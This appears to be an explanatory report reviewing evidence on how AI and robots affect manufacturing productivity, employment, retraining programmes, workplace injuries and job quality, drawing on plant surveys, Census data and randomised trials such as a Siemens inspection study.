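Manufacturers that already used AI in 2017 grew faster over the next four years. Each additional standard deviation of AI use was associated with 0.8 percentage points more growth in employment by 2021, 0.5 points more in sales and 0.3 points more in labour productivity. Employment in the whole sector shrank by 1.5% over the same period, so early users did not necessarily add jobs. With one standard deviation more AI use, a firm that would otherwise have matched the sector's decline would still have lost about 0.7% of its workers.

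Economists call this fall followed by growth a productivity J-curve, but the later gains are small compared with the first loss. In the firm data, AI use was associated with about 2% lower productivity by 2017 and then with 0.3% faster productivity growth by 2021. The two measures are not identical, but they suggest that the average firm had not yet made up its loss. McElheran and colleagues can't say when gains overtake losses, partly because they don't know what year each firm adopted AI.

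The growth figures also cover only firms that survived until 2021. If ten firms with 100 workers each adopted AI, one closed and the other nine grew to 105 workers each, employment at the survivors would rise by 5% even though total employment fell from 1,000 to 945. McElheran and colleagues acknowledge that the later results are less certain than the early losses and probably too favourable.

### Why older plants lose more

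The age of a firm or plant changes the effect of AI more than any other characteristic in the study. In the firm data, the estimates imply that one standard deviation more AI use raised productivity by about 3% at a five-year-old firm, but lowered it by about 2% at a 25-year-old firm and by 4% at a 50-year-old one. In the 2021 plant data, the productivity loss and the fall in headcount were concentrated at plants at least 25 years old, though the difference in headcount effects between older and younger plants is only marginally significant.

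Old factories depend on routines built up over decades. McElheran and colleagues cite research on an American car plant where workers wrote problems on whiteboards so that engineers and managers could fix them for everyone on the line. Older plants that adopted AI gave up some practices of this kind. Fewer front-line workers took part in reviews of performance figures or knew the production targets. Management software may have made the reviews seem unnecessary, but the plants then lost the knowledge that workers had contributed.

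The share of the productivity loss that this explains depends on how it is calculated. The December version of *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (2025) estimates that abandoning the practices alone would cut productivity at older plants by 32%. It compares this with a total loss of 68% and so attributes about half the loss to abandoning them. An April version put the share at one-third. Percentage losses this large can't simply be added together, because each applies to the productivity left after the others. Losses measured in logarithms can be added, and on that basis the December figures also give about a third.

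Firms that put more weight on reaching new markets also lost less productivity when they adopted AI, while competing on low prices did not reduce the loss. This fits the task model, in which new orders determine whether an automating plant can keep its workers.

### Real costs or an accounting effect

The dip in a J-curve could also come partly from the way companies keep their accounts, according to the economist Syverson, writing for the Economic Innovation Group (EIG), an American research organisation. A manufacturer that pays a team to put up a new building records an investment. If it pays the same team to redesign production around AI, it records only a cost, although the new design will also be useful for years. Measured productivity falls during the redesign and later rises by too much, because the accounts leave out an asset that is now helping to produce the goods. With earlier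 technologies, Syverson writes, productivity could be understated for well over a decade.

Whether the dip in productivity was real or an accounting effect matters to workers, because an accounting effect doesn't eliminate jobs. McElheran and colleagues argue that the dip in their data was mostly real, because they also found larger stocks of unfinished goods, more robots and fewer workers. Accounting can't explain the fall in headcount, though it may still exaggerate the fall in productivity.

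### How many manufacturers use AI now

The 2021 survey predates ChatGPT and similar tools. The Census Bureau now asks businesses about AI every two weeks, and the answers depend heavily on the wording. Until November 2025 it asked about AI used "in producing goods or services", a wording meant to exclude simple tasks such as drafting emails, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). Since then it has asked about AI in any business function.

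Allen (2026) calculates in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* that the change raised the rate of AI use in manufacturing by 7.5 percentage points, or 159%. That implies a rise from about 4.7% of manufacturers to 12.2%, the largest proportional increase among the five big industries Allen compares. Most manufacturers that used AI at the end of 2025 were therefore probably using it in the office rather than to make things.

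| Who uses AI | When | Share |
|---|---|---|
| US factories, broad definition | 2021 | 23% |
| US manufacturing firms, in producing goods or services | autumn 2025 | about 5% |
| US manufacturing firms, in any business function | end of 2025 | about 12% |
| US manufacturing firms, in any business function | February 2026 | 14% |
| US manufacturing workers, generative AI for their job | November 2025 | about 40% |
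| All US businesses, in any business function | early October 2026 | 25% |

The February figure comes from *AI Adoption in US Manufacturing Has Quadrupled Since 2023* by Digit, a software vendor whose growth claim mixes results from the old and new questions. The October figure comes from *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a page of Census data from the consultancy Kent Applied. The figure for workers follows from Allen's report that generative AI use in manufacturing rose by 14.5 points, or 58%, in a year.

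A 2021 survey found that 23% of factories used AI, while a biweekly survey four years later found that only 5% of manufacturing firms did. The figures are hard to compare because one covers factories and the other firms, and because the questions differed. The 2021 survey gave managers lists of activities and technologies, while the biweekly survey has a single general question about the past two weeks. That question is more likely to miss AI built into specialised software, which EIG (2026) warns people may not know they are using.

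The share of firms using AI also understates the share of people who work at such firms, because most firms are tiny. According to Allen, firms with at least 250 workers make up 0.9% of American firms but employ 56% of workers. About 41% of these large firms used AI in October 2026, according to Census data in Willison's *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (2026). Across all industries, *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) puts adoption at 18% of firms in the winter of 2025–26, but 32% when firms are weighted by workforce.

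A high adoption rate need not mean much change on the factory floor. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) reports that businesses are most likely to use AI in sales and marketing, while production, distribution and sourcing are among the functions where they are least likely to use it. These figures come from about 117,000 businesses, but only around 10% of those the Bureau contacted replied. Keen AI users may have been more or less likely to reply than other businesses.

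### What businesses and industries show about employment

In the latest Census supplement, 95.7% of businesses that use AI said it had not changed their headcount over the past six months, while 2.3% said it had increased it and 2.0% said it had reduced it (Tabarrok, 2026, *AI and Employment*). Information was the only sector where fewer than 92% reported no change, so at least 92% of manufacturers that use AI must have reported none.

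Answers from Europe are similar. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia. About 69% of their firms used AI, but nine in ten executives reported that it had no effect on employment over the previous three years. They expected small cuts over the next three. The survey covers many industries, so it is only indirect evidence about European factories.

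These reports are consistent with the job losses that McElheran and colleagues found. A firm that uses a chatbot to write advertisements has little reason to reorganise its production line. Bonney and colleagues found that American businesses that used AI in more functions and invested more in changing their operations were more likely to report cutting headcount. Both results suggest that AI affects headcount mainly when a business changes how it works. But a firm that was already restructuring might adopt AI, change its operations and cut jobs at the same time, so the link does not prove that AI caused the cuts.

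The mix of jobs may change even if the total doesn't. In a survey of American executives, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues found that routine clerical roles were declining and relative demand for skilled technical roles was rising.

Employment statistics could show job losses from AI that firms do not attribute to it. *Execution and Evaluation* (Gan, 2026) looks for such losses by comparing the same occupation in different industries. It scores occupations by how much of their work is execution, such as entering data or drafting a report, rather than checking whether the result is right. If AI replaces execution, bookkeeping jobs should disappear faster in industries that use a lot of AI than in those that use little.

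The evidence that AI use slows the growth of execution-heavy occupations is weak. Between 2022 and 2025, these occupations grew about 0.5% a year more slowly in sectors where more firms had used AI in 2017. But the estimated gap was about as large for 2016 to 2019, before generative AI, though that estimate is imprecise, and it was close to zero for 2019 to 2025. The link also reversed when Gan adjusted for the use of specialised software. A finer comparison of 198 industries found no clear link between earlier AI staffing and which occupations shrank after 2022.

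Gan's study focuses on white-collar work, so its findings apply more to a factory's planning office than to its assembly line. Gan found that execution-heavy occupations have grown slowly since at least 2012, a trend that a study beginning in 2022 might have wrongly attributed to AI. According to a Brookings review, the wider evidence on AI and demand for labour is inconclusive, partly because researchers' measures of which jobs AI can affect give conflicting results.

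### Where AI use is concentrated

Business use of AI varies much less between American states than robot exposure does between commuting zones. In the winter of 2025–26, 18.9% of businesses in North Carolina used AI, compared with 17.9% nationally, a difference within the margin of error. The NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence* also reports that rates differ by only a few percentage points across the south-eastern states, and that rates in Texas and California are close to North Carolina's.

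State rates of AI use count all businesses, so they don't show well where factories use AI. Colorado and the District of Columbia had the highest rates in 2024, according to BNN Bloomberg's *AI use by U.S. businesses small but growing rapidly*, and the District has hardly any manufacturing. States with many software and professional firms will rank high even if their factories use no AI, while a state with many car plants can rank low because manufacturing is in the lower half of sectors for AI use.

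In the 2021 survey, AI use was higher at plants with more equipment, more spending on cloud computing and more union members, after adjusting for size and industry. AI in production is therefore probably most common in places that already have large, modern factories, many of which also have robots.

The gains and losses may occur in different places, even within one company. McElheran and colleagues estimate that when some of a firm's plants used AI, labour productivity at its other plants was about 40% higher. That estimate relies on the same kind of instrument as the 44% loss, so it calls for the same caution. One explanation is that plants share what they learn from the software. Another is that the company moves work to plants that are not reorganising. In that case, a town could lose factory jobs to one of the company's plants in another state, even though that plant had not adopted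 AI.

Old industrial regions may be most at risk in the short run if job losses are concentrated at plants more than 25 years old. Generative AI could affect regions more evenly because, according to Brookings, the office and clerical jobs most exposed to it are not especially concentrated in particular local labour markets. A clerk laid off from a parts factory can apply to a nearby hospital or insurer, but a machine operator there may have few similar employers within reach.

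## Experiments with AI assistance and retraining

Unlike plant surveys, which can link AI to lower productivity, randomised trials can show whether AI made individual workers better at their jobs. Researchers randomly choose who gets an AI tool or a place on a training course, so later differences between the groups should come from the tool or the course. Few published trials of AI involve factory workers. Trials of retraining are larger and longer, but most participants were low-paid or jobless, and few had lost factory jobs to machines.

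### Inspectors at a Siemens factory

*Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) reports the most informative trial with factory workers, which compared two ways of presenting an AI system's advice. The trial took place in the summer of 2021 at a Siemens electronics factory in Zug, Switzerland. All 56 available workers on one shift took part. The researchers excluded six who ran out of time and two who approved every product, leaving 48 workers with an average of almost 14 years' experience.

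Each worker had 35 minutes to judge 200 photographs of circuit boards, 28 of which had defects such as a missing component. Software gave every board a quality score from 0 to 100. The researchers told workers that a score below 90 suggested a defect and that the software could be wrong. Some workers, chosen at random, saw only the score. The others also saw a heatmap, which highlighted where the software suspected a problem.

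The main measure was balanced accuracy:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of good boards approved + share of defective boards rejected)

Someone who approved every board would be right 86% of the time but have a balanced accuracy of only 50%. The last two rows of the table follow from the published rates.

| | Workers with score only | Workers with score and heatmap | Software alone |
|---|---|---|---|
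| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 95.6% |
| Share of defective boards found | 82.0% | 93.0% | 92.9% |
| Defective boards missed, out of 28 | about 5 | about 2 | 2 |
| Good boards rejected, out of 172 | about 8 | about 1 | 3 |

The heatmap helped mainly because workers who saw it overruled correct advice 1.4% of the time, compared with 6.5% for workers who saw only the score. Workers with the heatmap also caught more of the software's mistakes (97% against 86%). The heatmap didn't make inspection faster, as both groups took about five seconds per board.

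Everyone in the trial had AI advice, so it doesn't show whether inspectors do better with AI than without it. Defects were also much more common than on a normal production line. In a second experiment, with 113 American radiologists, heatmaps raised balanced accuracy by 4.7 percentage points. But the radiologists who saw them overruled only 51% of the software's mistakes, compared with 58% for those who did not, so an explanation can apparently make bad advice more convincing too.

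### What the inspectors added to the software

The software alone was more accurate than the average worker who saw only its score. Workers with heatmaps found about the same share of defects as the software and wrongly rejected about two fewer good boards out of 172. Whether that saving would cover an inspector's wages depends on what a scrapped board costs. A factory can therefore use a trial of how well AI helps inspectors to estimate what it would lose without them. Senoner and colleagues are more hopeful, and argue for keeping people involved because 73% of workers with heatmaps did better than the software.

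Factories have other reasons to keep inspectors. For *Humans in the Loop* (Armstrong and Shah, 2026), researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology studied more than twenty companies, including manufacturers, mostly by interviewing managers. They found that the person who inspects parts often has other tasks on the line, and that a quick look by a person can be faster than a camera system. Some manufacturers in regulated industries also want a person to check the product alongside the software. Inspection software might leave headcount unchanged for these reasons, but interviews can't show how often it does.

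### Generative AI for technicians and operators

Many manufacturers have young technicians starting out as their experts near retirement. Some told Armstrong and Shah that they hoped an AI assistant that draws on machine manuals would help beginners diagnose faults sooner, though they doubted that generative AI could meet a factory's quality standards. In a 2026 study with the Manufacturing Institute, Deloitte similarly suggests that a new technician could film an unfamiliar fault and get repair steps within minutes, without waiting for an expert. Deloitte offers no trial evidence for this, and it sells advice to companies adopting AI.

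Most studies of such assistants are too small or too informal to test the idea. *Intelligent Manufacturing Support* (2025) asked three people at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee to rate an assistant's answers to six questions about equipment. *Factory Operators’ Perspectives on Cognitive Assistants for Knowledge Sharing* (2024) tried out several assistants over two years and interviewed people at two factories, but it measured opinions and had no comparison group.

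*Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) compares a chat assistant with an ordinary dashboard of charts in a manufacturing scenario. People who used the chat assistant felt less mental strain and finished the easier tasks faster, but both advantages shrank as the tasks got harder. The result is more relevant to a production planner choosing between schedules than to a technician repairing a press.

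### Whether novices or experts gain more

Trials in other kinds of work have had conflicting results. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) studied 5,179 customer-support agents whose employer introduced an AI assistant in stages. Agents with the assistant resolved 14% more problems per hour. Novices and less skilled agents improved by 34%, while the most experienced agents hardly improved. In a randomised online experiment with 1,174 adults, an AI assistant reduced the productivity gap between more and less educated people on a business problem (Gálvez and Lombardi, 2026, *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*).

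*Human-Algorithm Collaboration in Gig Work* reports a large randomised experiment at Instacart, a grocery delivery company, with software that guides workers to products on shop shelves. The software improved efficiency by 3.3% and quality by 3.8%, and experienced workers gained more than inexperienced ones. Finding and picking items in a shop is closer to handling materials in a factory than customer service is.

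Experienced workers also seem to have gained slightly more from AI help with inspection. When Senoner and colleagues repeated the circuit-board task with people recruited online, heatmaps raised balanced accuracy by 6.3 percentage points, compared with 7.7 for the Siemens workers. This result doesn't support the idea that beginners gain most.

The type of help may explain the difference. A support assistant can suggest the answer a skilled agent would have given, which a novice lacks. A heatmap shows only where to look, and the inspector still has to know whether a mark is a fault or a harmless reflection. An assistant for maintenance technicians would probably fall between the two, because it could suggest a likely cause, such as a worn bearing, but the technician would still have to reach the bearing and replace it properly.

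Too much experience might also be a disadvantage. *Algorithm Augmented Work*, which tested IT support workers, proposes that people with a moderate amount of experience do best with software's advice, because beginners can't tell when it is wrong and experts too often reject it when it is right. The Siemens workers who saw only a score were experienced and rejected correct advice fairly often, but the trial didn't test whether their experience was the reason.

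AI could therefore narrow the skill gap among technicians who diagnose faults but leave it unchanged, or widen it, among people who inspect or handle parts. Armstrong and Shah found no consistent effect on the skills employers required. Some of the tools they studied were meant to reduce the expertise a task needed, while others required as much expertise as before or more.

### Whether the skill lasts without the tool

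The Siemens trial doesn't show whether workers learned from the AI or only followed its advice, because they had that advice throughout. Technicians who learn from an assistant can take that knowledge to another employer, but those who only follow its instructions may be no better off when the software fails or the job ends.

The most direct evidence comes from *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026), in which undergraduates studied an unfamiliar topic and wrote an essay, with or without AI, and then took a test without it. Those who had used AI scored higher immediately, and a smaller gain remained a week later. The gain lasted for students who used AI as a tutor but faded for those who had it write for them. Students probably chose how to use the AI, which would make this difference weaker evidence than the overall result, because more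 conscientious students may have preferred to use it as a tutor.

Gálvez and Lombardi also gave their participants a follow-up task without AI. They conclude that the assistant narrowed differences in performance while people used it, but that underlying differences in skill still affected how well they did without it. An employer who tested workers only while they used the assistant would miss those differences in skill.

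Relying on AI could also weaken people's existing skills. In a study of colonoscopies, a type of visual inspection, experienced doctors working without AI found precancerous growths in 28.4% of procedures before their clinics adopted it and 22.4% afterwards. But as *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) explains, the study covered only nineteen doctors, and the patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection. The finding is a reason to occasionally test factory inspectors without their software, but it is too weak to support a prediction that they will lose their skills.

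### Training for jobs in a particular industry

Sectoral training programmes prepare people for specific jobs that local employers are trying to fill, usually in health care, information technology or manufacturing. *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (Katz, Roth and colleagues, 2021) reviewed four randomised evaluations with 6,465 participants. In the year after training, applicants who were offered a place earned 14% to 39% more than those who were not. In the three evaluations with longer follow-up, gains of 12% to 34% remained in the latest year available. Gains from earlier training schemes had often faded.

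Participants earned more mainly because they got better-paid jobs. They were not much more likely to be employed. The table shows results for individual programmes, including the four in the WorkAdvance trial.

| Programme | Sector | Length of training | Effect on average earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per Scholas (WorkAdvance), New York | IT | 15 weeks | +26% in year 2, +14% in year 7 |
| St. Nicks Alliance (WorkAdvance), New York | Environmental clean-up | 5–12 weeks | not significant in year 7 |
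| Madison Strategies (WorkAdvance), Tulsa | Transport, manufacturing | 2–32 weeks | not significant in year 7 |
| Towards Employment (WorkAdvance), Ohio | Health care, manufacturing | 2–32 weeks | not significant in year 7 |
| Wisconsin Regional Training Partnership, Milwaukee | Construction, manufacturing, health care | 2–8 weeks | at least +27% in year 2 |
| Project QUEST, San Antonio | Health care | 1–3 years | over $4,500 in year 11 |
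| Year Up, several US cities | IT, business and finance | 1 year | +34% in year 5 |

The year 7 results for WorkAdvance come from *Employment and Earnings Effects of the WorkAdvance Demonstration After Seven Years* (Kanengiser and Schaberg, 2022). Kanengiser and Schaberg also found that three of the four sites (all except Madison Strategies) raised the share of people earning at least $40,000 a year. This suggests that some participants gained even where average earnings did not clearly change. Other programmes aimed at particular industries, including a large federal scheme for health care jobs, had no effect on earnings after three years.

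WorkAdvance cost between $5,200 and $6,700 per participant, according to MDRC's *New Findings Show That WorkAdvance Sectoral Training and Advancement Program Boosts Earnings*. At Per Scholas, participants earned $6,281 more than the comparison group in the sixth year (Arnold Ventures' *Long term follow up of the WorkAdvance study*). That single year's gain roughly equalled the programme's cost per participant, but only at Per Scholas, the most successful of the four sites.

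### Results for manufacturing courses

The longest-lasting gains came from programmes that trained people for health care and IT, which is evidence that workers can prepare for jobs outside factories. The evidence on training for factory jobs is mixed. Neither of the two WorkAdvance sites with manufacturing courses clearly raised average earnings in the seventh year. The Milwaukee programme did raise earnings in its second year. An important difference is that an association of employers and unions ran it and designed short courses around what particular employers asked for.

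All three sites also trained people for other industries, and the published averages combine everyone, so poor results in transport could hide a gain from manufacturing courses, or the reverse. The two WorkAdvance sites were new to this kind of programme, whereas Per Scholas and the Milwaukee partnership had years of experience. At first, the new sites placed many people directly in jobs. Later, they trained most participants before placing them. Katz and colleagues interpret the results before and after this change as a sign that the training itself matters, beyond help with finding a job.

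### Who gets a place and who finishes

The programmes screened out many kinds of applicants before the trials began. WorkAdvance required sixth- to tenth-grade reading and mathematics, depending on the site, and Per Scholas required a high school qualification. Other requirements, such as passing a drug test and attending interviews and introductory sessions, probably discouraged less motivated applicants. The trials randomised only applicants who passed this screening, so they don't show what training would do for people who failed the tests or gave up early.

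Many people who were offered a place did not get a qualification. About two years after joining the WorkAdvance trial, 54% of those offered training at Per Scholas had an IT-related credential, compared with 8% of the comparison group. The earnings estimates include everyone offered a place, even those who dropped out, so people who finished probably gained more than the average. A plant that wants all its assemblers to requalify should still plan for a completion rate well below 100%.

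### Retraining displaced workers

A worker who loses a job at a car plant differs from most people in these trials. WorkAdvance accepted people from low-income families who were unemployed or earned less than $15 an hour. Their average age ranged from 31 to 35 across sites. The studies of individual workers in the Netherlands and Denmark found that older people lost more from automation, and in China workers over 45 did not train more when robots arrived.

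Raising a low income is also easier than replacing a good one. If a programme raises a participant's pay from $32,000 to $38,000, that is a large gain for someone who has never earned more, but a machine operator who used to earn $55,000 would still be $17,000 worse off. Training also takes time away from work. An operator who gives up $40,000 in wages for a long course, and earns $5,000 a year more because of it, needs eight years to recover the lost wages. A 60-year-old may retire before then.

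According to Katz and colleagues, American government training programmes for workers who have lost their jobs have a mixed record, with few large and lasting gains. They think sectoral programmes could fill an important gap for these workers, partly because the courses often last six months or less. That is plausible, but the programmes' success with motivated, low-paid 30-year-olds is only indirect evidence that they would work for laid-off welders in their fifties.

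### What happens when everyone has the tool or the training

Trials usually keep jobs and pay fixed. Siemens paid its workers their normal salaries during the experiment, and nobody's job depended on the result. If AI lets each support agent resolve 14% more problems, resolving the same number of problems takes about 12% fewer hours. In the task model, the employer could cut staff or use the savings to win more business. A trial that compares individual agents can't show which the employer will do.

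Pay could also fall while performance improves. If an AI assistant let beginners repair a press as well as technicians with ten years' experience, both groups might do better in a trial. But once every factory had the assistant, more people would qualify for the job, and Autor and Thompson's expertise model predicts that its pay would fall. Experienced technicians could then earn less, even if the assistant made their work easier.

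A trial also tests a tool that already works, on a task that researchers have set up carefully. The plants in McElheran and colleagues' survey had to fit AI into existing production, and their productivity fell at first. Both findings can be right, because an inspector can become more accurate while the factory's productivity falls during a year of reorganisation.

Retraining programmes have a similar problem when they expand. Suppose a town has 50 vacancies for maintenance technicians, and a programme trains 20 people who all get hired. If employers would otherwise have filled those vacancies with other local applicants, a trial of the programme would show a gain for the 20, but total employment would stay the same. The town gains if the vacancies would have stayed empty, or if a company expands there because trained technicians are available. If the programme trained hundreds of displaced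 workers for the same 50 jobs, most would not get one, even if the course was good.

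## Job quality: injuries, health, pace of work and control

People who keep their jobs when a factory automates may find the work safer, or more exhausting. Studies of injuries and health are mostly about robots, and they suggest that factory work becomes physically safer as robots spread. In surveys of workers, which mostly cover AI and other software, most AI users say that AI has improved their jobs, and most also say that it makes them work faster.

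### Injuries and drug deaths in the United States

Gihleb, Giuntella and colleagues (2022), in *Industrial Robots, Workers' Safety, and Health*, combined injury records from American workplaces with a measure of robot exposure in each commuting zone. They found that a one-standard-deviation rise in exposure reduced injuries by about 1.2 per 100 workers a year. This is a large effect, considering that American manufacturers recorded only 2.7 injuries and illnesses per 100 full-time workers in 2024. (The study covers earlier years, so the two figures are not strictly comparable.)

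A plant's injury rate can fall without any of its jobs becoming safer. Suppose 3 of a plant's 20 welders and 4 of its 80 other workers get hurt in a year, which is 7 injuries per 100 workers. If robots replace 10 of the welders and every remaining job stays equally dangerous, the plant will have about 5.5 injuries a year among 90 workers, or 6.1 per 100. The plant has fewer dangerous jobs, but a displaced welder who takes an equally dangerous job in a warehouse is no safer.

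The car industry could distort the result, as in the regional studies of employment. If carmakers improved safety for other reasons, such as lighter tools, researchers could wrongly attribute the improvement to robots.

Gihleb and colleagues also found that drug- and alcohol-related deaths and mental health problems increased significantly in the zones more exposed to robots. This can happen even as factories become safer, because the injury figures cover only people at work, whereas the deaths can include people who lost jobs in factories or in local shops and services.

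### Does job protection explain the German results?

Gihleb and colleagues used data on the same people in Germany over time. A one-standard-deviation rise in robot exposure reduced the physical intensity of their work by 4% and disability by 5%. It had no clear effect on mental health or on satisfaction with work and life. Because the researchers compared people with themselves, these gains are less likely to have arisen because workers in dangerous jobs left. The results also fit the evidence that German plants with robots often moved their workers to less routine occupations.

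Stronger job protection could explain why mental health worsened in the United States but not in Germany. Robots did not lead to mass layoffs in Germany, so workers there probably had less reason to fear them.

This explanation is plausible, but comparing the two countries can't confirm it. The American figures describe whole areas, while the German ones follow individuals and could miss harm to relatives and neighbours. The United States also had an opioid epidemic that hit many old industrial towns hard, and Germany had none of similar size. Comparing more countries would be a better test, but so far researchers have done this only for injuries and deaths at work.

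### Injuries in 18 European countries

De Simone, Guarascio and Reljic studied 15 manufacturing industries in 18 European countries from 2011 to 2019, using instrumental variables. They summarise their findings in *Robots Boost Workplace Safety, But Only in High-tech and Well-protected Economies* (Social Europe, 2025). The percentages in the table come from ITIF and show the effect of a 10% rise in robots per worker.

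| Where | Injuries | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| All industries and countries | −1.96% | −0.07% |
| High-tech industries | −9.98% | −0.22% |
| Countries with strong worker protection | −4.84% | −0.1% |
| Low-tech industries | no improvement | no improvement |
| Countries with weak worker protection | no significant effect | no significant effect |

The effect on deaths is tiny. A 0.07% fall in the 3,286 workplace deaths the European Union recorded in 2022 would mean about two fewer deaths. The average effect on injuries is larger. If it holds for bigger increases in robot use, doubling the number of robots per worker would reduce injuries by about 13%.

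The estimate for high-tech industries is probably too large to be the effect of robots alone, since it implies that doubling robots would halve injuries. De Simone and colleagues attribute the gains partly to modern equipment, better ergonomics and the training that often comes with robots. A firm might make all these changes at once, and some of them would reduce injuries without any robots.

De Simone and colleagues suggest that firms in low-tech industries, where a large share of accidents happen, automate mostly to cut costs. These firms may then speed up the work and spend less on training, which would cancel out the benefit of giving dangerous tasks to machines.

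Safety improved most in Finland, Denmark and Belgium, which have strong unions and comprehensive protection for workers. The effect was weaker in a group that includes Germany, France and Italy, and absent in a group that includes Poland, Hungary and Greece. This pattern supports the idea that job protection matters, but the countries also differ in wealth, in safety inspections and in what their factories make. The pattern doesn't hold for the United States, where injuries also fell even though workers have weaker job protection than most western Europeans. Job protection may therefore explain more of the difference in mental health than of the difference in injuries.

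Under-reporting probably doesn't explain the fall in recorded injuries. Workers who fear that a robot will replace them may hide minor injuries, but that fear should be weakest in countries such as Finland and Denmark, where recorded injuries fell most.

De Simone and colleagues reject the objection that robots reduce injuries simply by replacing people, citing a meta-analysis that found robots had little or no effect on total employment. This finding answers only part of the objection. In the plant with 20 welders, the firm could hire 10 technicians to replace the welders who left. Total employment would stay the same, but injuries would fall because fewer people would do the dangerous work.

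### What workers say about AI

The largest body of evidence on AI and the quality of factory jobs comes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries. In early 2022 it surveyed 5,334 workers and 2,053 firms in manufacturing and finance in seven countries. *Artificial Intelligence and the Labour Market*, by Green, Salvi del Pero and Verhagen, reports the results for workers who use AI.

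| Effect of AI, according to workers who use it | Manufacturing | Finance |
|---|---|---|
| Works at a faster pace | 77% | 75% |
| Has more control over the order of tasks | 59% | 58% |
| Has less control over the order of tasks | 21% | 20% |
| Has better mental health | 55% | 54% |
| Gets fairer treatment from managers | 43% | 45% |

More than 60% of AI users in manufacturing also said their physical health had improved, and 63% of users across the two sectors said they enjoyed their work more. One likely reason is that AI takes over dull work. About twice as many employers said AI had automated repetitive tasks as said it had created them.

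The benefits are uneven. People who develop AI or manage others who use it were the most positive, while people who only work with it were less so. Men and graduates reported larger improvements in health than women and people without degrees. Employers more often expected AI to harm older and low-skilled workers than to help them. An average for manufacturing may therefore reflect the experience of engineers and managers more than that of machine operators.

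The reports of faster work are harder to interpret. Green and colleagues note that a faster pace need not cause more stress if workers also have more control. A maintenance technician whose software lists ten worn parts may have more to do in a shift, but can choose where to start and no longer has to rush to a sudden breakdown. An assembler on a moving line has no such choice. The published averages don't show how many workers reported both a faster pace and less control, the combination most likely to do harm.

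A Japanese survey of more than 10,000 workers, which Green and colleagues also cite, found both higher job satisfaction and more stress where employers had adopted AI or planned to. Workers also described their work as less routine and more complex. The same job could be both more satisfying and more stressful, since a harder task can be more interesting as well as more tiring.

### How AI makes work safer and more intense

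The OECD also commissioned nearly 100 case studies in eight countries, analysed in *The impact of AI on the workplace* (Milanez, 2023). The researchers interviewed workers, managers, software developers and worker representatives, mostly in manufacturing and finance. Case studies can show how a change comes about but not how common it is.

At an Austrian manufacturer, workers used to operate a machine that straightens steel rods, and accidents could happen. AI now controls the machine, and the workers watch it from behind a barrier. A worker in another case described the tasks AI had taken over as "the three Ds: dirty, dangerous and dull." Software that inspects products can also spare people hours of staring at nearly identical parts.

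Losing the dull tasks can also make a job more tiring. Suppose an inspector checks 100 parts an hour, and 90 of them are obviously good. If software passes those 90 and the company gives the inspector 40 doubtful parts an hour instead of 10, the inspector handles fewer parts but makes four times as many difficult decisions, without the short breaks that easy parts provided. A developer at a Canadian manufacturer told the researchers that the company had left some easy tasks to people for this reason.

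Milanez also found that some employers raised their performance targets after they introduced AI. Workers reported stress from learning new systems and worried about closer monitoring. In a few cases, all of them in manufacturing, AI lowered the skills a job required. These easier jobs might eventually pay less, as the expertise model predicts, although pay had not changed in most of the case studies.

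### People the surveys miss

The OECD surveyed people who were still employed after their companies adopted AI, so its results exclude anyone who had lost a job because of it. Suppose 10 of 100 workers lose their jobs and are worse off, while 63% of the other 90 enjoy their work more. The share who gained is then 57%. About a fifth of the workers would have to lose their jobs for that share to fall to half. But the share who gained is a poor measure of the overall effect on well-being, because losing a job can harm one person far more than slightly more enjoyable work helps another.

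Managers also choose where to use AI. If they start with the most dangerous or tedious tasks, early users will report larger improvements than later ones. If they install it on lines where they already plan to raise output, workers may blame the software for a faster pace that would have come anyway. The case studies are also open to selection bias, because the researchers could recruit companies through personal contacts, and firms with unhappy workers probably had less reason to take part.

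The workers came from online panels, which leave out people without internet access, and the survey predates ChatGPT's release. The OECD repeated both surveys in 2026, covering more than 22,000 workers and 8,000 employers across 13 countries and a wider range of industries. Worry about job security affects job quality even without layoffs, and an early brief from the new surveys, the OECD's *The employment impact of AI*, reports that workers remain substantially worried about their job security even though most employers don't expect AI to reduce their headcount soon.

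### Involvement in decisions

Some researchers expect new technology to give factory workers more say. Companies lose money whenever expensive equipment stops, so managers need operators who can solve problems on the spot. Others expect "digital Taylorism", a software version of the early-twentieth-century system in which managers broke jobs into small steps and dictated how to do each one.

In *Industry 4.0 and the Job Quality and Well-Being of Manufacturing Workers*, Adeniji, Boxall and Cheung (2026) tested both ideas with a 2020 survey of 147 people recruited through Prolific, an online research platform. Most lived in the United States or the United Kingdom. Only 70 were operators, and the other 77 were engineers or technical specialists.

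Participants reported which of 12 digital technologies they worked with and how often they took part in decisions such as which methods to use and how fast to work. They also reported how fully they used their skills, how much pressure they felt, how satisfied they were with their jobs and how healthy they were. The researchers divided the technologies into three groups by how common they were and estimated how strongly use of each group was linked to involvement in decisions. An estimate of 0.40 means that someone whose use of the technologies was one standard deviation higher was 0.40 standard deviations more involved.

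| Technologies | Share of participants who worked with each | Link with involvement in decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud computing, cybersecurity, connected devices | 42–50% | +0.18 |
| AI, sensors, predictive maintenance, simulation and similar tools | 23–34% | +0.40 |
| "Smart factory": digital copies of production, integrated systems, advanced robots | 7–17% | −0.27 |

People who were more involved in decisions were more satisfied with their jobs and more often felt calm and content. None of the technologies was significantly linked to work pressure or the use of skills. Adeniji and colleagues conclude that the results favour the optimistic view, but they think highly automated plants may involve specialists in decisions more than they involve operators. They also cite a study of management data from 5,609 European manufacturers that linked digital technology to greater involvement.

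The evidence linking smart-factory technologies to lower involvement is weak. Without any adjustment, the two are uncorrelated. The negative link appears only when the analysis accounts for the use of other technologies, which tend to be used alongside smart-factory ones. With so few participants, such an estimate could easily change in another sample.

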